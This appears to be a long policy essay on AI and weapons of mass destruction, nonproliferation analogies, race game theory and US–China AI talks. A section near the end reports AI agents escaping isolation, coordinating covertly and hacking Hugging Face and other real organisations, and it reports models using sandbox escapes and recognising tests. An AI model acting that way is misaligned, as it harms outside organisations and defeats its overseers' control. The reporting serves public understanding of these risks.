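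So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the other hand, the organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being caught. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn beginners into virologists, but it doesn't show that AI is no help to a bioterrorist.

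*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models and found that bad advice from the models was another cause of the result. Many people had taken the result to mean that hands-on skill was the obstacle and that better models would therefore change little. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 went on to use the right materials and method. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

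The 41 percent may overstate how much better advice would help, because people who recognized bad advice were probably also more careful in the lab. But the reanalysis makes it risky to rely on the 2025 result for current models. On tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were already 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to a study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to biological harm need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience never offered much protection.

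No one has published a laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models. The AI company Reflection ran a small paper-based trial comparing how well its new model Beam and the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped a novice plan an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift". But the report also notes the small sample and a large outlier. The trial was too small to distinguish between the two models, so it can't rule out that both help.

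### What developers report about skilled teams

Anthropic uses two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

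The apparent conflict with the laboratory trial arises because the two address different questions. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved with 2025 models. Anthropic was deciding how strict its safeguards should be for a much stronger model, and a careful company should tighten safeguards before anyone has proved they are needed.

In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes these results, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed it.

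The threshold has also changed from helping moderately resourced teams with expert support to standing in for world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it is hard to judge from the company's announcements alone how quickly the danger is growing.

Skilled teams are already trying to use AI for dangerous work. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing *The Guardian*, reports five cases in countries Anthropic did not name. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics,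 so some of these scientists may have meant no harm. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told *The Guardian* that in such cases AI amplifies expertise people already have.

If Lentzos is right, the most immediate danger comes from trained scientists with well-equipped laboratories, some of whom may work for governments. Hendrycks and his co-authors designed their nonproliferation programme mainly for terrorists and pariah states. A state laboratory is harder to cut off, though it may be easier to deter.

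Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots add relatively little to the risk, according to enikos.gr's account of *New York Times* reporting. He and other experts worry more about models trained directly on genetic data. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a Pentagon-funded study based on a year of surveys and workshops with weapons experts, found that AI had brought "evolution" in the spread of weapons of mass destruction but no revolution yet. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to make existing nuclear weapons programmes more efficient without enabling newcomers to start their own. They also point out that a group has to want such a weapon and then has to deliver it. Their study predates the 2026 models, but whether a group wants such a weapon doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

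### Attacks on computer networks

The evidence on cyber operations is stronger because researchers can run a whole attack in a simulation. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could do the same to a well-guarded bank.

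Models have improved since. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 already published software flaws, it rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of those flaws may have appeared in its training data. A more telling result comes from Mozilla, which had used earlier Claude models to repair its Firefox browser all year. Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many flaws as its predecessor.

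OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity fits these results. But that level describes how well a model can break into systems, and the number of people an attack would kill depends on what those systems control and how quickly engineers can restore them. A biological weapon could cause deaths on a nuclear scale, but the evidence that AI makes building one feasible is still mixed. AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is much better established, but it is still a guess whether they could cause harm on that scale.

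### The conditions behind nuclear nonproliferation

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. Treaties and inspectors helped limit the spread, but conditions were favourable. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large, costly plants using equipment that few countries could supply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave countries without the bomb a reason to accept not having it.

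Secret know-how mattered less than people often assume. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in under three years. Governments have been able to tolerate this because a design is useless without fissile material.

| | Compute | Model weights | Know-how |
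|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | The best chips are, for now | Not after publication or theft | Only the newest methods |
| Visible? | Large data centres are; single servers are not | No | No |
| Few suppliers? | Very few for the best chips | Few at the frontier, more just behind | No; many researchers publish |
| What could suppliers offer in a bargain? | Chips or rented computing power | Use of a model without a copy of it | Safety methods |

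#### Compute

Chips come closest to meeting the nuclear conditions. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) otherwise reject the nuclear comparison, but they accept that AI developers, like bomb-makers, need a scarce physical input. Hatz reports Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as verifying compliance with nuclear ones, provided inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods early enough.

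Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that chips are scarce enough for nonproliferation to work. They point to large-scale smuggling and expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with less hardware, whereas the amount of uranium a bomb needs has not fallen by half every year or so.

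Chip controls are better at restraining a state that wants to train a frontier model than a small group that wants to misuse an existing one. Training takes tens of thousands of chips or more, in a building that a satellite can see, while running a downloaded model may take only a few servers in a rented room. Small models trained on biological data are even harder to catch. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used genetic models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively lightweight model can do this.

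#### Weights and know-how

Model weights meet the conditions for nuclear-style nonproliferation only while a company keeps them secret. The owner of stolen plutonium can tell that it is missing, but a company still has its weights after a thief copies them, so it may not notice the theft. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so secrecy usually protects a capability only briefly unless governments stop developers from publishing their models' weights.

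AI know-how spreads through papers, conversations and people changing jobs. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals close behind them would leave little time for it. Soviet spies obtained a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, whereas a spy for an AI company could steal the finished model.

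#### Peaceful and harmful uses

Nuclear technology has a dividing line between civilian and weapons use that AI models lack. Nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade material, and inspectors can readily recognize the two processes that produce it, enriching uranium to that grade and extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries on this basis.

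Companies are trying to separate acceptable uses from dangerous ones themselves by checking who their customers are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one model, with strong safeguards for the general public and fewer for vetted organisations. This arrangement is sensible but crude. Help Net Security reports that the public version blocks most biology research tasks, so it must stop far more students and doctors than terrorists.

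### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, accepted inspections and got help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many of them complain that the five have not kept their promise, but almost every country has joined.

A similar bargain over AI would have to include something worth having, such as chips, cheap access to the best models, or help with safety. Chips are riskier to offer than reactors. A country can use a reactor for decades without getting any closer to a bomb, while a country that receives 100,000 chips for its hospitals and universities can use them to train whatever models it likes. A supplier could instead rent out computing power that it could later cut off. China would probably refuse for that reason, since it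 is already turning away American chips for fear of dependence.

The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard it is for the leading country to propose such a bargain. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while other countries gave up the chance to build one. Boudreaux and his colleagues conclude, in Hatz's summary, that a plan that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be and what each would gain from restraint.

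American chip policy makes the same mistake, since Beijing has no reason to help Washington stay ahead. But the two governments might both want to stop bioterrorists, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. A narrow agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists seems more achievable than one that also settles which country leads in AI.

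Other researchers in Hatz's review stress that the years just after 1945 were unusual. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and governments briefly but seriously discussed giving up control of it. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and experts still disagree about whether it could.

### The critics and the case for defence

By September 2026, the nuclear analogy had "won out" over dozens of others, according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She finds some use in it, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might harm millions. But a missile does its damage when someone launches it, whereas a released model does harm only later, when other people misuse it. The critics want governments to act in the time between release and misuse.

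Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison with weapons of mass destruction most directly, writing that AI is "not a weapon at all". They argue that having more people with physics doctorates also makes it easier for a country to build such weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. This analogy is weak because each doctorate takes years to earn, while an AI model can be quickly copied many times.

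Their better argument is that a crude nuclear bomb from 1945 would still transform a small country's position in the world, while a five-year-old AI model gives an army very little. AI's value therefore depends on how good it is compared with a rival's, and there is no single moment of acquisition for a treaty to prevent. This is convincing for competition between states but less so for terrorism, because a model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus would remain just as useful for that after better models came out, unless defences had improved.

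Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could help people do serious harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that a new capability is very expensive for the first developer to reach it, but that the cost then falls quickly until many others can afford it. To stop the spread, governments would have to control smaller and smaller developers and eventually ordinary computers. She would instead use the time before a capability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare society.

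In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation concentrates AI in a few companies, which creates single points of failure, and leaves everyone else unprepared once a dangerous model gets out despite the controls. They would put most defences where the harm occurs. For example, a request for a persuasive email usually gives a model no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email service can check the sender's address and the links, and detect thousands of identical messages.

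In biology, strengthening defences means screening orders for synthetic DNA, spotting outbreaks sooner and making vaccines faster. These measures would also help against natural diseases and attackers who don't use AI. Some of this work has begun. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

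Klyman and Piliero would restrict what states do with AI, as earlier agreements did for other technologies. They cite Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and a Cold War agreement on how American and Soviet warships should behave near each other. Such rules can survive changes in technology. But American officials later accused China of breaking the 2015 promise, and terrorists don't sign such agreements.

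### What delay can buy

Supporters of nonproliferation can accept most of this and still want controls, because defences take time to build. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. They object to the idea that controls could permanently stop the technology from spreading, which few supporters claim.

How much a delay helps depends on how long it takes to build a defence. Suppose a dangerous capability becomes freely available 6 months after the first company develops it, and controls could stretch that to 12 months. If a defence takes 15 months to build, the controls cut the period of danger from 9 months to 3. If a small water utility needs ten years to replace its old software, the same controls cut the period from 114 months to 108, which hardly helps. Controls are most useful when someone is close to finishing a defence,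 and they only postpone the harm if nobody is working on one.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to give itself time to protect its weights better, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic has thousands of engineers and the best bug-finding model in the world, so most hospitals and town councils presumably need much longer to fix their own systems.

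Controls are still needed alongside spending on defence, because some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is much more reassuring about fraud and ordinary hacking than about an engineered pandemic, because society can absorb many small failures and learn from them.

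### How a poor analogy can still teach

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison without claiming that AI and nuclear weapons are alike. In the 43 works she reviewed, researchers use nuclear history to borrow ideas about deterrence, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and to make bold proposals seem worth discussing. Differences between the two technologies can be as instructive as similarities. Trying to copy the IAEA for AI, for instance, shows which parts of the technology inspectors could and could not track.

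Her sample favours this conclusion because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history. Scholars are also more careful with analogies than politicians are. A researcher who compares AI to nuclear weapons may discuss the differences at length, but a minister who hears the comparison may remember only that countries trying to build such weapons are bombed or sanctioned.

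### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. No terrorist or foreign government was involved. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

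Later that month Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, had attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older model.

Guarding the weights and keeping chips from terrorists would not have prevented any of this, because the models had not been stolen and their owners were running them. Rivalry with China does not explain it either. Haste may make such accidents more likely, but a developer with no foreign competitor would still have to test whether its models can hack, and could still do so carelessly. Isolating powerful models during development is the only measure in the nonproliferation programme that addresses this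 danger.

Developers are making some progress in keeping models inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and gave its models tasks that mostly could not be solved without getting out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, Help Net Security reports. But Mythos 5.2 also flagged more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, so it may behave worse when it does not treat a situation as a possible test.

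The better nuclear precedent for this danger is the regulation of power stations. Hatz reviews proposals that would require AI developers, like reactor operators, to show in advance that their work keeps certain risks below a set limit. Developers would also have to report agreed types of accidents and near misses so that other companies could learn from them. Neither rule requires stopping the spread of AI or getting ahead of anyone. But a developer can report only what it notices, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

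## Does talk of a race bring the race about?

Some critics fear that talk of an AI race will start one because people believe it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing. They argued that it could make other governments feel threatened and crowd out discussion of safety, and so help start a real race. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the argument in 2025, after an official American commission had called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

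In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, the depositors rush to take out their money, and the bank fails. If the bank was already insolvent, the depositors only found out early. Likewise, if the United States and China were going to race over AI anyway, people who talk about the race are only describing it.

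The first exchanges between the two countries fit Merton's pattern in part. In October 2016 the Obama White House published two reports on AI, mostly about research, jobs and safety. Chinese planners studied them before writing the 2017 plan, which Eric Schmidt and others in Washington then read as a challenge. But Chinese officials had also watched Google's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and they could see from the match that the technology mattered, without any American rhetoric.

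### Two states decide whether to race

In a hypothetical game, two states each decide whether to hold back on advanced AI or race for it, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's scores, and the other state scores the same way.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Holding back is therefore better when p is more than two thirds.

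Suppose each government starts out 70 percent confident that the other will hold back. The expected payoff is 2.8 for holding back and 2.7 for racing, so neither races. Then politicians in one country spend a year saying that the other is racing, and their government's confidence falls to 60 percent. Its expected payoff is now 2.4 for holding back and 2.6 for racing, so it begins to race. The other government notices and does the same. Each ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and the politicians can claim they were right, although neither country was racing when they first said so.

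Talk can also change how much people think winning is worth. If they come to believe that the winner takes everything, the score for racing alone might rise from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever p is. Even complete trust no longer helps, because a state certain that its rival will hold back scores 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes this structure, and disputes that the AI race has it.

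A race can begin when only one of the two states believes that the winner takes everything. Suppose American leaders put the value of racing alone at 5 while Chinese leaders still put it at 3. The Americans will race whatever China does. Once Chinese leaders understand this, they can get 0 by holding back or 2 by racing, so they race too, even though they never believed that the winner takes everything. An observer in Washington would see China racing and conclude that Beijing had wanted superintelligence from the beginning.

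The first country to build superintelligence might gain lasting dominance. If so, the politicians have described the race correctly, and the technology, rather than their talk, causes it. The self-fulfilling prophecy argument therefore depends on the reasons for doubting that lasting dominance would follow.

Talk also makes little difference when governments are far from the threshold at which they would change their minds. In the first game, a state that is 95 percent confident in its rival can hear many alarming speeches and still hold back, while one that is only 10 percent confident will race even if every speech is friendly. The threshold depends on the scores. In the example by Katzke and Futerman, who call the situation a "trust dilemma", restraint is the better choice once p exceeds one ninth. Nobody can measure the real scores, which gives people who claim to know them a lot of influence.

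### Enmity and the leader's safety

Race talk might also make the two sides more hostile to each other. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first published as a technical report in 2013, the leading team takes fewer safety precautions the more the teams mind losing to each other. The model calls this aversion enmity. Someone who says that a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control of AI is recommending an enmity of 1, the model's maximum.

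The model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI settles everything, that only its builder's precautions matter, and that haste always helps. It also assumes that all the teams are equally hostile to one another, and that each chooses the safety level that is best for itself given the others' choices. In the model, teams can't inspect one another or sign an agreement.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found something they had not expected, which is that information can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1:

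| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

A team that doesn't know where it or its rivals stand must weigh the added danger of rushing against an uncertain gain. A team that learns it is weak, or a leader that learns its rival is close behind, has a reason to take that risk. Much American talk about the race consists of such information, including David Sacks's estimate that China was six to nine months behind. The model gives some reason to worry about such talk, but it can't show whether a particular estimate made anyone less careful. It also counts against the more open race that Kreps prefers.

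Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster too. With full enmity and no information, the chance rises from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five. A speech about a race between two countries leaves out most of the teams, since several companies in each country are also competing with one another.

Armstrong and colleagues fix the level of enmity at the start of their model. They can therefore say how much harm follows if enmity rises, but evidence that speeches raise it has to come from other sources.

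### When caution can last

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models both the value of winning and the danger of haste. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still has a chance x, less than one half, of coming first. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the added danger.

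A country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but bears the cost c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both speed up. If it is smaller, both can stay cautious, as long as each expects the other to do so.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. The gain from speeding up alone is then 2. If the danger is 3, both countries can safely stay cautious. If they come to believe that the first prize is worth 18, the gain rises to 4 and both speed up, although neither AI nor the danger has changed. Believing that the danger is smaller would have the same effect. Trump has encouraged both beliefs by saying that whoever wins AI wins and by calling the warnings a hoax.

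In this model, a country should always speed up if its rival does, because the full cost c falls on both as soon as one hurries, and a second reckless country adds no danger. That last assumption seems doubtful, since two hurried projects have two chances to go wrong. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk. A country might then have good reason to stay cautious even while its rival hurried.

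In a longer version of the game, countries invest round after round until one of them reaches AGI. Caution is easier to sustain if a steady pace earns more along the way and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Suppose the first prize is 18 and staying cautious together earns each country 0.5 more per round than speeding up alone would. The countries can stay cautious if the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, but not if it is 50 percent, because too little time remains for the steady earnings to matter. Telling a government that AGI will arrive next year may therefore push it towards racing even if nobody mentions China.

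Abraham and colleagues don't think trust alone is enough. They want the United States and China to share what they know about the dangers and to be able to check each other's conduct, since neither can punish cheating it can't see. Their model assumes that the two countries have the same payoffs and beliefs, which they don't in reality. They acknowledge that it also leaves out a possible advantage for the country that comes second. Another RAND author, Root (2026), extends a similar analysis to risks that accumulate over time in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

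### The missile gap

The American fear of a "missile gap" between 1957 and 1961 is the best historical test of whether mistaken talk can feed an arms race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies tried to predict how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, and circulated their joint views within the government as National Intelligence Estimates.

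| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Perhaps 100 by 1960 and 500 by 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |

Historians now usually estimate that the Soviet Union had about four missiles ready to launch in 1961. The United States had several dozen by the end of that year. American intelligence agencies had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could produce, without knowing what the Soviet government had ordered, and they cut their estimates sharply once satellites had photographed the likely launch sites.

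By then the supposed gap had affected American policy. Eisenhower doubted it but still accelerated several missile programmes, and Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 election. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but the next month Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build land-based missiles. The United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. In a speech that year, McNamara said the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known the Soviet Union's real plans. He added that the American build-up had in turn influenced Soviet plans.

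McNamara's account comes close to describing a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Americans feared a large Soviet missile force that did not exist and built a large force of their own. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

But the build-up continued after McNamara corrected the mistake, within weeks of taking office. The air force, the missile companies and many members of Congress still wanted the missiles. This suggests that the false numbers helped to start programmes that other interests then kept going. American alarmists didn't invent the danger by themselves, either. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he could not afford because he wanted the West to believe he had them.

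It is also hard to know what the Soviet Union would have done if the Americans had built less. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts with later Soviet deployments and found that, from the early 1960s, the forecasts were usually too low. Soviet leaders kept building missiles after the American total levelled off. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, told Congress that the Soviets built whether America built or cut. He was partly defending his budget, but the missile counts supported his claim.

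The missile gap is only a loose parallel for AI. American officials now say that the United States is ahead, so the equivalent mistake would be to believe that China is about to catch up, or that Beijing has a large AGI programme. That mistake would be harder to correct, because a satellite can find a launch pad or a big data centre but can't show what a company has trained there. And the American missile programme existed because of the Soviet Union, while American AI companies would build very large models to sell to banks and programmers even if China had none.

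### American and Chinese talks on AI

Race talk has not made cooperation between the United States and China impossible. Their officials have discussed AI more as the race talk has grown louder. The two governments held their first meeting on AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they held no second session before President Biden left office. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

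Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first talks took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also arranged a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

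Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He wanted to use it to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The main announced result was the 19 November understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks due that month.

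The understanding is vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, which is much broader. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted some minimum limits on AI but had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

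Bessent said AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". Many warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor, who would be too slow. If that is acceptable, the governments have to decide whether a swarm of drones may also choose its own targets, and how large an attack must be to count as major. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

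The incident channel might be more useful. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without a quick explanation, the country attacked might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate.

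But an official can pass on only what a company has reported. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data site. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australians on 10 September, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. The White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define the incidents it would cover, as the Greek technology site InfoCom observed. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running.

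These talks suggest that describing AI as a race does not block all cooperation. At a White House press conference the day after Shenzhen, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and also said that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Bessent also saw no conflict between agreeing on guardrails and trying to win the race.

But neither the military understanding nor the incident channel would slow AI development, because neither restricts chips, training runs or the release of new models. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has compared the new channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. Both sides were adding missiles quickly when that hotline began operating, and they continued to do so. A hotline can make an arms race less likely to end in war without slowing it.

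The race also limits what the negotiators can ask for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so Bessent's department was restricting China's computing power while he negotiated with Beijing.

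Some of Bessent's claims were also more alarming than the facts. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, though OpenAI's agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July. If American officials believe him, they will see less reason to restrain American developers and will be slower to recognize an accident that begins in the United States.

### Whether the rivalry would survive other words

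Sceptics think this argument overstates the effect of words. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that powerful states compete because none can be sure what the others intend. Well before American officials began talking about an AI race, he predicted that a richer China would try to dominate Asia and that the United States would try to stop it. The two countries disagree about Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea, and each would want better military technology than the other whatever their leaders called the contest.

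Recent policy offers some support for this view, because more talk of a race has not meant tougher American measures. Biden's officials introduced the chip controls in 2022, though in public they usually spoke of managing competition responsibly. Trump's officials talk constantly about winning the race, yet in December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of better chips to China. Beijing put more money into its own chip industry in response to the controls, and it would probably have done so even if Washington had announced them in friendly terms.

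Governments also have reason to ignore much of what they hear. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Chinese diplomats know that American politicians exaggerate before elections, and they can look at budgets, chip orders and data centres instead. On this view, a speech about the race matters abroad only when Congress funds what the speaker recommends.

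The opposing school in political science holds that states' interests depend partly on how they see each other. In a well-known example from 1995, Alexander Wendt wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. The weapons alone can't explain this. But Americans trust Britain because of a long alliance, and making them see China the same way would take much more than a change of vocabulary.

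The sceptics are probably right that the rivalry would continue if everyone stopped saying "race", but that doesn't make it a race to superintelligence. Two rivals can compete for decades over trade and military technology without either accepting a serious risk of losing control of AI. The case for accepting that risk depends on the claims that the winner would dominate permanently and that China is close to reaching superintelligence first. These claims raised the score for racing alone from 3 to 5 and lowered a government's confidence in its rival. If they are wrong, officials could do far more to prevent a race by correcting them in public than by replacing the word.

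## How the frames justify export controls and domestic restrictions

Claims that the winner in AI would dominate permanently and that China is close behind can start an arms race. Governments also use these claims to justify measures that would otherwise be hard to defend, such as banning their own companies' exports or investigating their own scientists. They can use fear of a weapon of mass destruction in the same way. Some of these measures may be wise and others unwise, but people tend to argue for all of them in the same four steps.

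### An argument in four steps

The case for export controls and domestic restrictions starts from the premise that losing the AI race would mean total defeat. Trump's AI Action Plan opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a goal that rules out settling for second place. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and his co-authors write that if only one country had superintelligence, it could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

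The arms race frame also implies that time is short. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Making policy usually takes longer than that, so a government that believes him has to act before it has finished studying the problem.

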